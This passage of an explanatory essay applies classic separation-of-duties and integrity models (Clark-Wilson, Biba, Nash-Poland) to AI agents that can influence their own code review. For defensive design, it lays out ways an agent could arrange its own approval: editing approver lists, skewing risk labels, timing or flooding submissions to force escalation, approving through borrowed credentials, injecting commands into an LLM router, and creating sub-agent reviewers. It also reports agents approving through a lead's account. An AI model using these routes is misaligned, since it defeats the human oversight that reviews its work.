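# Separation of duties when AI agents can influence who reviews them

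## What separation of duties is, and three ways an AI agent can weaken it

Separation of duties, which auditors also call segregation of duties, is the rule that an organisation splits a consequential task so that no party can complete it alone. For example, a large cheque may require two signatures. Governments and banks write the rule into their internal controls, and software companies apply it when they require someone other than a change's author to approve it. That author is now often an AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as editing files, running commands, opening requests and sending messages. Some of those tools can also affect the review process. If an agent can influence who reviews its work, where a request goes when nobody answers it, or whose name is recorded on the approval, the organisation can follow every formal step of the rule without anyone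 independent checking the work.

### The purchase and its four steps

The idea is far older than computers. *Accounting control* (Mepham, 1986) traces the word "control" to "counter roll", a duplicate record that clerks kept to check the entries on the main one. The medieval English Exchequer, which handled the Crown's revenue, relied on such duplicates. Anyone paying in gave the money to a teller, who wrote the sum on a parchment bill and threw it down a pipe to a separate office. There an official notched the sum into a stick and a clerk entered the bill in a book. The stick and the book had to agree before the chamberlains split the stick, gave one half to the payer and kept the other. Sir Geoffrey Gilbert, a judge whose account of the system appeared in 1738, explained that the office that charged a debtor was separate from the office that took the money so "that there may be no Collusion".

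The usual modern example is a purchase split among four employees. One places the order, another counts what arrives at the warehouse, a third records the supplier's invoice and compares it with the order and the count, and a fourth releases the payment if the records match. This split catches honest errors, because a clerk's miscount won't match the invoice. It also catches fraud by one person, because a buyer who invents a supplier can place an order, but the warehouse will have no delivery to count. If one employee handles all four steps, no one else has a record to check theirs against. *Segregation of duties*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, lists fake vendors, fraudulent payments and concealment among the results.

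Versions of the rule differ in strictness. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) includes a summary of the purchase example, with a requisition as the first step and no separate invoice, in which a different person performs each step. SAMA's *Segregation of Functions*, a 2019 rule of the Saudi central bank, only forbids giving one person unrestricted authority to initiate a transaction, commit the bank to it, pay and account for it. Read literally, that lets one person do three of the four. The difference mostly disappears for a reviewed software change, because there are only two steps, making and approving, and both versions forbid the same party from doing both.

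The move from cash to software was gradual. According to *Internal control* (Hay, 1993), American accountants in 1936 defined "internal check and control" as measures to safeguard cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of bookkeeping; by 1949 their definition also covered operational efficiency and adherence to managers' policies. Today the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Federal Internal Control Standards* calls for changes to computer systems to be "authorized, documented, tested, and independently reviewed". Executive branch agencies must build their controls to these standards, and the 2025 edition took effect with fiscal year 2026, according to GAO's web page on the standards, *The Green Book*.

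### Collusion, the exception auditors have always stated

Standards that call for separation of duties acknowledge that it may not stop people from working together. GAO writes that separation of duties lowers the risk of management override, in which a manager uses a higher privilege to suspend or skip the review rule, but "cannot absolutely prevent it because of the risk of collusion". An older American auditing standard, PCAOB's *Consideration of Internal Control in a Financial Statement Audit*, warns that collusion and override can defeat automated controls as well as manual ones. For example, someone can disable the routine in a program that reports transactions over a credit limit. A US government security requirement, reproduced in CSF Tools' *Separation of Duties*, aims only to "reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion".

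Separation of duties therefore protects against one party acting alone, and a second party adds protection only if it would sometimes refuse when the first is wrong. GAO is concerned with employees who collude to commit fraud. For AI agents, it is more useful to define collusion broadly, as any coordination between the two sides that defeats the review, whether or not they openly agreed to it. If an organisation is too small to split the work at all, GAO tells managers to design alternative controls.

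### Makers, reviewers and the accounts they act through

The maker is the party, human or AI, that prepares the change or action under review. The reviewer is the party whose approval the rule requires before the change takes effect. In *LoopSkill* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents that write code, the reviewer gets the exact version that the maker produced and may inspect it and decide on it, but may not edit it. The restriction makes sense because a reviewer who rewrites part of a change becomes the maker of that part. Giving the reviewer the exact version prevents confusion over which change was approved, but the reviewer can still misjudge it, as *LoopSkill* acknowledges.

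Review software deals with people only through their accounts. An account is a named entry in a system that has permissions attached to it and under which the system logs actions. A credential is whatever a user presents to act through an account, such as a password, a key or an access token. Any person or program that holds the credential can act as the account. The PCAOB standard, written long before AI agents existed, warns that separation of duties can break down when staff can gain more access than their duties need. The approver list sets out who may approve what and includes the rules that route requests.

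AI agents strain this arrangement because they take many actions themselves. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes them as systems that can decide and act autonomously toward complex goals with limited human supervision. The draft says the scale and range of these actions could grow exponentially.

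### A change to a bank's payments software

Suppose an AI agent proposes a change to the code that a bank's payments software uses to resend transfers after a network failure. A mistake there could pay a customer twice. Ten people are qualified to review the change, and the bank requires two approvals. If nobody answers a review request within 24 hours, it goes to a duty manager.

The AI agent might influence this review directly, by editing a setting. It might also do so indirectly, by supplying something the routing depends on, such as the wording of the request, a label, the time of submission or a risk rating. Or it might use persuasion to influence the judgement of a person who has a choice to make. Taking away the agent's permission to edit the approver list stops direct influence but not the other two kinds, because the agent, like any maker, still has to describe a change, submit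 it and answer questions about it.

An AI agent can weaken separation of duties without bad intent. If told to get its work released promptly, it may label a change "minor" because earlier changes in the same project carried that label, or name the reviewer who replied fastest last time. Human developers do the same, so the problem is largely an old one. But an AI agent can submit hundreds of changes a day, while a developer submits a few, so a small habit in how the agent fills in a form can change the overall flow of reviews. An AI agent may also hold the credentials of the person it works for, whereas colleagues seldom hold each other's.

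**Reviewer assignment** is the process of deciding who reviews a given request. At the bank, ten names on the approver list give 45 possible pairs of reviewers. An AI agent that can edit the list could cut it to three names, which leaves three pairs, or add an account it controls and supply one of the two approvals itself. A written instruction not to touch the list is weak protection. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) observes that a sentence in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for AI agents that work on code, "records what a team intends and does not enforce it". It also warns that when a change passes all its tests, the AI agent may have changed the tests, and it suggests a named human owner for test files and build scripts. The approver list should have a named human owner for the same reason.

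Indirect influence over assignment is harder to prevent, because reviewers' time is scarce and some sorting of requests by risk is hard to avoid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or uncertain. Whoever writes the risk rating therefore influences who reviews the request. For example, the AI agent might describe its change as "routine clean-up of retry code, low risk", and the bank might send routine work to whichever two of the ten are least busy. Two qualified people could then sincerely approve the change, though neither has ever dealt with a double payment. The AI agent could also get this result by persuading a coordinator that a particular pair knew the code best.

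**The escalation path** is the route a request takes when a reviewer refuses it, someone disputes the decision, the request is urgent, or nobody answers. The time at which an AI agent submits a request can be enough to change who reviews it. The agent finishes at six on a Friday evening and submits immediately, when the ten reviewers are at home. At six on Saturday, the request passes to the duty manager with a note that customers' transfers are failing. If the bank lets the duty manager approve it in the reviewers' place, one generalist with a queue of other problems replaces two specialists, even though every rule in the system worked as written.

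An AI agent can get the same effect as a Friday evening by submitting dozens of requests, which lengthens the queue so that some pass the 24-hour limit unread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a ceiling on each reviewer's load, above which the system must slow down, pause low-priority AI agents or bring in more reviewers. The ceiling helps the bank only if the 24-hour clock also stops, because the delay would otherwise send more requests to the duty manager. Direct influence would be cruder, such as shortening the limit to one hour or changing who counts as duty manager. Persuasion tends to come after a refusal, when the AI agent argues its case again to someone more senior who has not read the change.

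Most advice on this channel is about what to settle beforehand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) tells teams to name the person or role that owns the decision and to define the escalation route when they deploy the AI agent, because without an owner "escalation cannot end in an accountable verdict". It also says that reviewers should give an independent judgement before they see the AI agent's recommendation, and that an explanation should count as evidence only if it makes some check possible. Both of these measures are aimed at persuasion, and neither helps much if the duty manager lacks the knowledge to judge a payments change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that naming someone in an escalation table does not maintain their skills.

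**An identity claim** is a statement or record that a particular person or system gave an approval. This channel can fail even when assignment and escalation have worked correctly. For example, the bank's software picks two well-suited reviewers at random, and the record shows two approvals. One reviewer read the change, but the other has an AI agent that handles routine requests through that reviewer's account, and the agent gave the approval. If the same agent wrote the change, it has approved its own work. If a different agent wrote it, the bank has recorded a machine's assessment under a person's name, which may have some value but does not satisfy the rule. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that AI agents at the London startup Bashi AI submitted approvals through the technical lead's account as part of the intended workflow.

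An AI agent can directly influence an identity claim by using another party's credential or writing a false entry into the approval record. Less directly, it can write a summary such as "checked with Priya", which a second program then converts into an approval by Priya. The agent may also tell the duty manager that Priya has agreed, and the duty manager, who has no quick way to check, may believe it.

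The obvious response is to keep better records. *(No) Separation of Concerns* advises teams to record, for each change, which AI agent and configuration produced it and who approved it. But the record of who approved a change is only as reliable as the link between the account and the person, and how to establish that link is still unsettled. Booth and colleagues want access systems to tell AI agents from humans, and their open questions include "How do we bind agent identity with human identity" when a person has to authorise an action. Their comment period closed in April 2026. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since released a summary of the replies and, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still taking comments on a rolling basis.

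## What formal integrity models require of the approver list

Tying an account to a person was already a familiar problem in 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. The paper sets out nine rules for building separation of duties and other business controls into a computer system. Several of the rules protect the list of who may do what, so they apply directly to the bank's approver list. Katzke and Ruthberg reprint the paper with the findings of a three-day workshop where 38 researchers, security managers and consultants tested it.

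Computer security research at the time focused mostly on keeping military secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses usually care more about integrity, meaning that no user, even an authorised one, should be able to change records so that assets go missing or the accounts become wrong. Bookkeepers already had two defences. The first was the well-formed transaction, which lets staff change records only in set ways that keep them consistent with each other, as in double-entry bookkeeping. But consistent records don't prove that any goods arrived, and a computer usually has no sensors in the warehouse to check. The second defence, separation of duties, keeps the records in line with what actually happened by dividing a task among employees, as in the purchase split among four people, but it fails if they collude.

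### The nine rules and the argument behind them

The Clark-Wilson model divides data into constrained data items, which its rules protect, and unconstrained data items, which are everything else, including whatever a user types in. Only approved programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained data. Integrity verification procedures check that the constrained data are in a valid state, as an accountant does by balancing the books.

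At the bank, the constrained data would include the live payments code, the record of approvals, the approver list and the routing rules, including the 24-hour limit and the duty manager's name. Submitting, assigning, approving, escalating and releasing a change would each be a transformation procedure. The AI agent's proposed code and its description of that code arrive as unconstrained data.

Five of the rules are certification rules (C), which depend on a person's judgement, and four are enforcement rules (E), which software applies. The certifying party is whoever vouches for the programs and permission lists and may change them. The table follows the wording in Purdue University's lecture slides, *Integrity*.

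| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must correctly confirm that all constrained data are valid at the time they run. |
| C2 | Every transformation procedure must take valid data to valid data, and the certifying party must specify which data it may handle. |
| C3 | The permission list in E2 must satisfy separation of duties. |
| C4 | Every transformation procedure must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. |
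| C5 | A procedure that takes unconstrained input must turn it into valid constrained data or reject it, whatever the input is. |
| E1 | Only transformation procedures may handle constrained data, and each may handle only the data specified for it. |
| E2 | The system must keep a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data, and allow no others. |
| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a transformation procedure. |
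| E4 | Only the certifying party may change these lists, and it may not run what it certifies. |

Together, the rules support an argument by induction. Suppose a verification procedure confirms that the data are in a valid state s₀. By C2, any transformation procedure T takes a valid state s to a valid state T(s). By E1, nothing else can change the data. So s₁ = T₁(s₀) is valid, s₂ = T₂(s₁) is valid, and the data remain valid after any number of steps.

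The workshop's assurance group doubted that this would work outside toy systems. Its main objection was that "valid" had no clear definition. If it only means that the books balance, a user can corrupt the accounts in any way that leaves them balanced. Similarly, suppose the bank calls the approver list valid if it holds at least two qualified names. Someone could then delete eight of the ten names, one at a time, and every intermediate list would be valid. The 45 possible pairs of reviewers would shrink to one without breaking the induction. The bank therefore needs a stronger definition, such as a minimum of eight names with experience of each part of the code. It is harder to determine whether some longer sequence of permitted changes could still defeat the rules.

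Clark and Wilson's comments for the workshop report gave the verification procedure a more practical purpose than the induction's initial check, which is hardly needed because a system that starts empty is trivially valid. Businesses balance their books every year even when they have controlled each transaction, because they don't fully trust those controls. Clark and Wilson described this as another use of separation of duties, since a fraudster would have to defeat both the daily controls and the periodic check. For the approver list, the check has to cover facts outside the computer, so someone other than the list's owner would contact all ten reviewers and confirm that they still work at the bank, know the payments code and control their accounts.

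### Which duties the list has to separate

Each entry under E2 links a party to a procedure and the data they may use it on. The AI agent's entry might let it "submit" proposed payments changes, while Priya's lets her "approve" them. The duty manager's entry would cover only changes that have waited 24 hours. Software can enforce these entries, but C3 is harder because someone has to read the whole list and decide whether any party holds two duties that ought to be separate.

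That person will only find conflicts between things they regard as duties. If the bank treats submitting and approving as the only two, it could certify a list that also lets the AI agent set the risk rating, choose the label or restart the 24-hour clock, all of which affect who reviews the change. For C3 to protect the review, the bank has to treat assigning a reviewer and escalating a request as duties too, and the maker should hold neither. The workshop's group on granularity also warned that checking a list by eye becomes overwhelming once it covers hundreds of items. A position paper submitted there proposed writing down the conflicting duties and having the system enforce them.

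C4 requires a log from which an auditor can reconstruct the operation. The entry "approved by the duty manager, Saturday, 18:04" doesn't show why the decision reached the duty manager. The auditor would also need the exact code, the version of the approver list in force, the risk rating and who supplied it, and when the clock started. The approval procedure has to write this record itself. A note from the AI agent saying "checked with Priya" is unconstrained data and shouldn't become a log entry. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes audit logs of past actions in the stored data that systems should protect from unauthorised changes. The granularity group also wanted several independent logs, so that no single one had to be perfect.

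### The AI agent's description as untrusted input

C5 applies to the AI agent's description of its own work, and it is harder to satisfy than it looks. A procedure can check an account number's format and look the number up. If it receives the rating "low risk", it can check that "low" is a permitted value, but that doesn't establish whether the change is low risk. Checking the description's form therefore cannot make it safe to use for routing.

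The bank can comply either by having a trusted person set the rating or by calculating it from facts that the AI agent's wording doesn't affect, such as which files the change touches. Any change to the code that resends transfers could then go to two people who have worked on double payments. They would still read the description, and it might help them, but it wouldn't affect who was chosen.

The problem gets worse if the bank uses a language model to route requests. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* explains that in AI agents, the contents of a document enter the model's context with the same authority as the user's instruction. A sentence in the description such as "the platform team should review this" might therefore work as a command to the router. An ordinary program that matches file names against a table doesn't have this weakness.

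### Who may change the list

The first half of E4 bars the AI agent from editing the approver list or the routing rules, because the agent is not the certifying party. The second half bars the person who maintains the list from approving changes under it. A head of payments who decides which ten people are qualified, for example, can't be one of the ten. Without this restriction, that person could remove everyone likely to object and then approve the change. The restriction is inconvenient, because the person who best knows who is qualified is often a good reviewer.

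*L3M* (2026), a recent design for running AI agents, likewise bars any party that can author an effect from authorising it. An AI agent may edit a build file, but only a human can approve the edit. The approval is a hash, a short code calculated from the bytes that the human read, so any later edit invalidates it. An AI agent may give permissions to AI agents beneath it but never to itself, and *L3M* proves a theorem to this effect in the proof checker Lean.

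E4 doesn't specify who approves changes to the list. Many software teams keep such lists in the same repository as their code and send edits through the same review, so the list determines who may approve changes to itself. The workshop's assurance group noticed this circularity between E4 and C3. It found another in the database of user identities, which is maintained by a program that needs the database to work correctly. The bank can avoid the first problem by naming two control officers who approve every edit to the list, and by keeping their names in a separate system that the AI agent can't write to.

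The list also needs protection from changes to whatever contains it. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, examined this problem in Multics, an early operating system. Anyone who could modify a directory could change the access list of any file inside it, and the same held for every directory above it. Far more people could therefore gain access to a file than its list named. The report suggested a utility that would print the names of everyone who might gain access. At the bank, that printout might include an AI agent that can't edit the approver list but can edit the folder that contains it or the script that copies it to the live review system.

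According to the same report, renaming files can also invalidate an earlier check that a program touches only certain named files. Routing reviews by file name has the same weakness. If the payments folder has specialist reviewers and the shared utilities folder does not, an AI agent could move the retry code from payments to shared utilities in a harmless-looking tidy-up, then edit it a week later without specialist review. To prevent this, the bank would have to treat the move itself as a change to the routing rules.

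### What Biba's model adds and misses

MITRE's report is better known for the integrity model named after its author, Kenneth Biba. It gives every active program (a subject) and every piece of stored information (an object) an integrity level, which reflects how much damage improper changes could do and how far the bank, or in Biba's case the military, trusts the party involved. Write L(x) for the level of x. Under the strict version of the policy:

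- a subject s may read an object o only if L(s) ≤ L(o);
- a subject s may modify an object o only if L(o) ≤ L(s);
- a subject s may call on another subject t only if L(t) ≤ L(s).

A program may therefore read only information at least as trustworthy as itself and change only information no more trustworthy than itself. Biba proved that under these rules, information can't pass from a lower level to a higher one through any chain of programs. If a program with level L(s) reads the first object and writes the second, then L(second) ≤ L(s) ≤ L(first). The same holds at every later step, so the last object in the chain can't have a higher level than the first.

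Biba's theorem helps to trace the AI agent's indirect influence on reviewer assignment. Suppose the agent writes a description, a second program summarises it, a third turns the summary into a risk rating, and a fourth uses the rating to pick two reviewers. Each program might look harmless when the bank examines it alone. Under the theorem, the choice of reviewers deserves no more trust than the original description, however many programs lie in between. The nine Clark-Wilson rules could catch the same fault, but only if the certifier recognised the summary and the rating as unconstrained data.

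However, Biba's policy would stop the review if applied strictly. The AI agent has a low integrity level, so it can't call the high-integrity program that assigns reviewers, and that program can't read a low-integrity request left for it. The model needs a way to accept low-integrity information after a check, and C5 provides one.

Biba also described looser policies. Purdue University's slides compare them by what each assumes about programs. The ring policy lets a program read anything, on the assumption that it can process bad input correctly. The low-water-mark policy also lets a program read anything, but the program's level then falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read:

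L′(s) = min(L(s), L(o))

Under this policy, a routing program that read one AI agent's description could no longer write to the high-level assignment record. According to MITRE's report, the only way to restore its write access is to restart the program.

Recent designs for AI agents apply these ideas. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, applies the low-water-mark rule to stored memories. Anything the agent derives from several memories gets the lowest authority among them, and only the owner can raise it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. *Flowsh* (2026), which presents a command shell for AI agents, reviews a policy that uses these labels to permit an action only if its arguments and the context that produced the request are all trusted. At the bank, this policy would stop an AI agent that had just read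 an untrusted description from assigning Priya, even if the command itself looked normal.

These labels cannot enforce separation of duties, because Biba's model has no way to record that two steps need two people. Its rules allow a senior developer with a high integrity level to write a change and then approve it, since both acts are within the permitted level. According to Purdue University's slides, the model also lacks procedures for deciding which subjects to trust, whereas Clark and Wilson assign that job to the certifying party.

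### Recording who performed each step

The simplest way to enforce E2 is static separation, which gives each person a fixed role. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), show why businesses seldom work like this. In their example, a clerk enters an invoice, a purchasing officer verifies it and a supervisor authorises payment. When invoices pile up, an idle purchasing officer will help to enter them, and a supervisor may verify an especially complicated one, but the officer who entered an invoice never verifies it too. This is dynamic separation, which bars one party from performing two steps on the same item.

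Nash and Poland proposed a version of dynamic separation that they called object-based. A user may perform a step on an item if:

1. the user has permission to perform that type of step on that item; and
2. the user has performed no other step on it.

This suits the bank better than fixed roles because its ten reviewers also write payments code. Priya may review Tom's change in the morning and submit one of her own in the afternoon, as long as she doesn't approve it herself.

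To enforce the rule, Nash and Poland attach a label to each item, with one space for each type of step. When someone creates the item, the system marks each space "not permitted" or "not yet executed". When a user performs a step, the system replaces the marker with that user's ID. Before allowing a step, it makes three checks: that the user has permission for this type of step, that the item allows it, and that the user's ID doesn't already appear against another step. If someone changes the data in a way that undermines earlier steps, the system can restore the "not yet executed" markers so that people have to repeat them. For the bank's payments change, the label might develop like this:

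| Event | Written by | First approval | Second approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent submits the change | AI agent | not yet executed | not yet executed |
| Priya approves | AI agent | Priya | not yet executed |
| AI agent edits the code again | AI agent | not yet executed | not yet executed |
| Priya and Tom approve the new version | AI agent | Priya | Tom |

The third row matters most with an AI agent, which can revise its code within seconds of an approval. Without the reset, Priya's approval would carry over to code she had never seen. *L3M*'s hash also prevents this.

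Nash and Poland also considered what happens when staff are away. At lunchtime, the only person present who may authorise an item might already have performed another step on it. They warn that if the rules stop work, staff will break them by borrowing passwords. Their solution is to let a different authorised user repeat the earlier step without changing any data. The second user's ID replaces the first user's on the label, and the first user can then perform the later step. They compare this to crossing out a signature on a document so that someone else can sign and take over the responsibility.

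Re-signing works between colleagues because the second signatory has a reason to check the change before accepting responsibility for it, but it is riskier with AI agents. Suppose Priya writes a change and an AI agent with permission to submit code re-signs it as the maker. Priya's name disappears from the label, so she can approve her own work. Or suppose a bank also lets the agent act as a reviewer, and a developer re-signs the agent's change without reading it. The agent could then supply one of the approvals for its own change. Both outcomes satisfy the object-based rule as written. The bank could prevent them by keeping every past maker on the label and barring all of them from approving, but it would lose the flexibility that Nash and Poland wanted.

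### Whether ordered labels are enough

Clark and Wilson claimed that businesses needed different mechanisms from the military's. Military systems used a lattice, a set of ordered labels in which any two labels have a lowest label above both. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria, used such labels to protect secrets, and Biba's integrity levels also form a lattice. Several researchers thought that lattices could also enforce the Clark-Wilson rules.

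Theodore Lee, a security specialist at Trusted Information Systems, proposed giving each procedure a label that listed the roles allowed to run it. According to Nash and Poland, the invoice example defeats this approach. Officers sometimes enter invoices and sometimes verify them, so they need both permissions, and the labels can't stop an officer from doing both on the same invoice. Lee's method can prevent this only by forbidding officers to enter invoices at all. Nash and Poland found the same fault in a model by Phil Terry and Simon Wiseman. The objection also applies to the workshop audit group's suggestion to replace "user" with "job function" in many of the Clark-Wilson rules.

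Two other proposals could enforce the object-based rule. William Shockley's system checked for conflicts each time it started a procedure and ended each running program after one transaction. Robert Jueneman wanted programs to identify their callers and apply any necessary restrictions. Nash and Poland accepted that both could work, but argued that an auditor would then see the extra check as the main control and that the lattice would do little. The extra check was the kind of distinct mechanism Clark and Wilson had said was necessary.

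Some workshop participants concluded that designers could build the Clark-Wilson rules on top of a suitable military-style system fairly easily. The granularity group agreed that designers could force the rules into Biba's framework but did not find this "particularly useful or enlightening". A similar argument followed over the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has seen one company's data may not see a competitor's. Nash and David Brewer argued in 1989 that standard lattice labels couldn't express this policy because the system kept no history of access. According to Purdue University's slides, the researcher Ravi Sandhu countered that lattices could implement it.

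Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a lattice mechanism. Nash and Poland have the stronger practical argument, since fixed role labels can't show whether Priya wrote the change she is reviewing, so the system has to look up what each person has done to each item. For the bank, trusted and untrusted labels would help keep the AI agent's words from influencing who is assigned to review, but the bank would still need a record of each person's actions to keep makers from approving their own work.

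### A payment device with two teams of approvers

Nash and Poland's other example is a real product, the Racal-Guardata RGL250, a battery-powered, hand-held unit for authorising payment instructions between bank branches. Several thousand were in use. A clerk typed in the instruction, two authorising officers checked it on the screen, and the device calculated an eight-digit code from the details and a secret key. The receiving branch could repeat the calculation to confirm that the instruction was genuine and unaltered.

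The device recognised up to twelve officers, divided into a Green team and a Yellow team. Each instruction needed one officer from each team, in either order, so two Green officers could not authorise it. The device recognised only two managers, who activated one or two officers from each team every morning for that day.

This arrangement was meant to impede collusion. If the twelve officers split evenly between the teams, they form 36 possible Green and Yellow pairs, but at most four pairs can work on any one day. Two dishonest officers would have to be on different teams and wait for a day when the managers activated both. Nash and Poland judged that this met Clark and Wilson's aim of making any planned collusion "safe only by chance". Strictly, that is true only if the managers pick unpredictably. By mid-morning, the four officers they picked also know that nobody else can authorise payments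 until the next day.

That last point matters more at the bank than it did for a clerk with a hand-held device. An AI agent that can see the day's roster and choose when to submit could wait for a pair who tend to approve quickly, without colluding with anyone or changing any setting. The bank could prevent this by choosing reviewers after each submission or by keeping the roster from the AI agent. It should also stop the AI agent from drafting the roster for a busy manager to sign, because the managers' independent choice protects the arrangement.

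The RGL250 satisfied several Clark-Wilson rules. It kept an audit trail of each instruction and the officers who authorised it, as C4 requires. Nobody at the branch could alter its procedures, which Nash and Poland count as meeting E4. Opening the case erased its memory and keys. But it failed E3, because clerks entered data without identifying themselves. Auditors accepted this, since the officers were individually accountable for checking the clerks' work.

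The bank couldn't safely copy that exception. The RGL250 had no separation between data entry and authorisation, so an officer could type in an instruction and then give one of the two approvals, leaving the second officer as the only independent check. If the bank doesn't identify makers, a maker could likewise give one of its two approvals. The object-based rule couldn't detect this because the label would have no maker to compare with the approvers.

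The manufacturer also suggested that a manager in a small branch could serve as an authorising officer, with the device holding two identities for that person. Nash and Poland assumed that some security authorities had accepted this because, with adequate controls outside the device, nobody in a small branch could hide improper switching between the roles. But this arrangement lets one person choose the day's officers and be one of them, which is hard to reconcile with the second half of E4. The device can't detect the overlap because it treats the two identities as two people.

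### One ID, one accountable person

Nash and Poland's label and all the Clark-Wilson rules about people compare user IDs, so they rely on each ID standing for one accountable person. In their comments after the workshop, Clark and Wilson wrote that separation rules have to refer to people, because people commit fraud, but that a computer has no direct way to tell whether two registered users are the same person. The only mechanism they could offer was more separation of duties, with two people needed to register each user.

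According to the workshop's group on identity, each ID must belong to a single human, and nobody may have two IDs within the same administration. People with several roles should switch between them under one ID. One person should authorise a new user, another should enter the user's details, and a separate set of people should grant the user's permissions. When someone delegates work, the system should transfer access explicitly "rather than by allowing the delegatee to operate under the delegator's identity". The AI agents at Bashi AI that submitted approvals through the technical lead's account broke this principle, which is nearly forty years old.

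Suppose the bank's AI agent has its own account and also holds Priya's credential. It submits a change under its own ID and approves it under hers.

- E3 fails first. The system checks the credential, finds it correct and authenticates the wrong party.
- E2 then allows the approval, because Priya has permission to give it.
- C3 fails without any change to the list. The certifying party correctly found that no ID could both submit and approve, but one party now controls two IDs.
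- Nash and Poland's label shows two different IDs and accepts both steps.
- C4 still produces a complete log, but the log attributes the approval to Priya, and an auditor who relies on it will question the wrong person.
- E4 survives only while the AI agent lacks the certifying party's credential. With that credential, it could rewrite the approver list as well.

The other rules, C1, C2, C5 and E1, concern programs and data, so the software can still enforce or satisfy them. They would keep malformed entries out of the approver list, for example, but they wouldn't reveal that Priya never saw the change. A periodic check under C1 might reveal this if it included asking Priya which approvals she remembered giving.

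Shared accounts cause the opposite problem. If five AI agents submit changes through one account, "payments-bot", the log can't show which of them wrote a faulty change. The object-based rule would also block one agent from reviewing another's work, even if the bank had good reason to think they were independent. The identity group ruled out shared IDs partly for this reason, and recommended giving people with similar jobs similar permissions instead.

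Separate accounts for AI agents don't fully solve this, because a program's account doesn't represent a person. One developer could start three AI agents, each with its own ID, and the label would accept them as maker, first reviewer and second reviewer. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) addresses it with a rule modelled on Clark and Wilson's, under which an AI agent's memory gains authority only when at least two independent sources support it. The sources must be independent by construction, meaning they use distinct authenticated channels or belong to different administrative domains.

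The bank could adapt this by recording who directs each AI agent's account and applying the object-based rule to those people as well as to the IDs. If Priya told the AI agent to write the change, her name would go on the label beside the agent's ID, and she couldn't approve the change. Three AI agents under one developer would count as one party. This record would need the same protection as the approver list, including requiring two people to open each new account, because an AI agent that could register others could supply as many reviewers as the rule required.

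## Checking whether an AI agent can arrange its own approval

The rule that makers may not approve their own work compares two names at the moment of approval, which is too weak if the maker can change beforehand who counts as an approver. Suppose the bank's AI agent starts two sub-agents (AI agents that do part of its work), gets both onto the approver list, and has them approve its change. The review software would accept the approvals because all three names differ. Clark and Wilson's rule E4 stops the AI agent from editing the list directly, but the agent may be able to edit something else that affects who is on it. The bank therefore has to check both what each party can do today and what the bank's rules would let that party become able to do.

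### How many people a task needs

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, define separation of duties by counting people. Suppose a task needs the permissions p₁ to pₙ. A k-person policy holds if no group of fewer than k users has all of them between its members. In symbols, for every choice of k − 1 users:

perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

The example is again a purchase, with one permission for each of its four steps and a policy that completing it must take at least three people (k = 3). Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, so she can record goods and pay. Bob works in accounting and in quality control, so he can record invoices and place orders. Neither can complete a purchase alone, but together they can, which violates the policy. A check that looked only for one person with too much power would miss this.

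For k = 2, software needs to read each user's permissions only once. For k = 3, it has to examine every pair of users, or 91 pairs for a bank with 14 relevant accounts. Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But the running time of a simple method grows exponentially only in k, and review rules rarely need more than two or three people.

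Most companies use role-based access control instead of checking the policy directly. They give permissions to roles such as "cashier", assign people to those roles, and declare certain roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may hold both. These exclusions are easy to enforce, but they may not achieve the k-person policy. If an administrator gives the "developer" role a permission to mark changes as pre-approved, every developer can release code alone, even though nobody holds two exclusive roles. Li and colleagues show that checking whether a set of exclusions enforces a policy is also coNP-complete, even in the simplest case, with pairs of exclusive roles and k = 2. They translate the task into a standard logic problem that existing solvers handle well in practice.

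The policy can also fail when permissions change over time. In another of their examples, Bob places an order, loses the permission to order and then gains the permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. The same could happen if the bank moved an AI agent from writing code to reviewing it while its last change was still awaiting review. An American standard for role-based access control includes a rule called "dynamic separation of duty", which stops a user from activating two mutually exclusive roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that the user can end the session and activate the other role in a new one. An AI agent can do this in seconds.

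The bank can't use the static version of the policy because each of its ten reviewers holds every permission involved. It needs to require that at least three independent parties, one maker and two reviewers, act on each change before it goes live. Nash and Poland's label enforces this as long as the list of eligible reviewers is sound.

### Whether permitted changes can add up to a forbidden one

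Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) is the classic treatment of changing permissions. It represents a system as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (such as a file), and a set of rights in each cell. Subjects change the table through commands. A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give anyone else the right to read it.

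Their safety question is whether some sequence of permitted commands can put a given right into a cell that lacked it. If the bank asked this about "approve" without further conditions, the answer would be useless, because the control officers can always add a reviewer. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting from the table any subject the bank trusts not to misuse the right. The bank can then ask whether the remaining subjects, including the AI agent, can obtain the right without the trusted subjects' help.

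No algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof builds a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along an endless tape reading and writing symbols, out of nothing but permissions:

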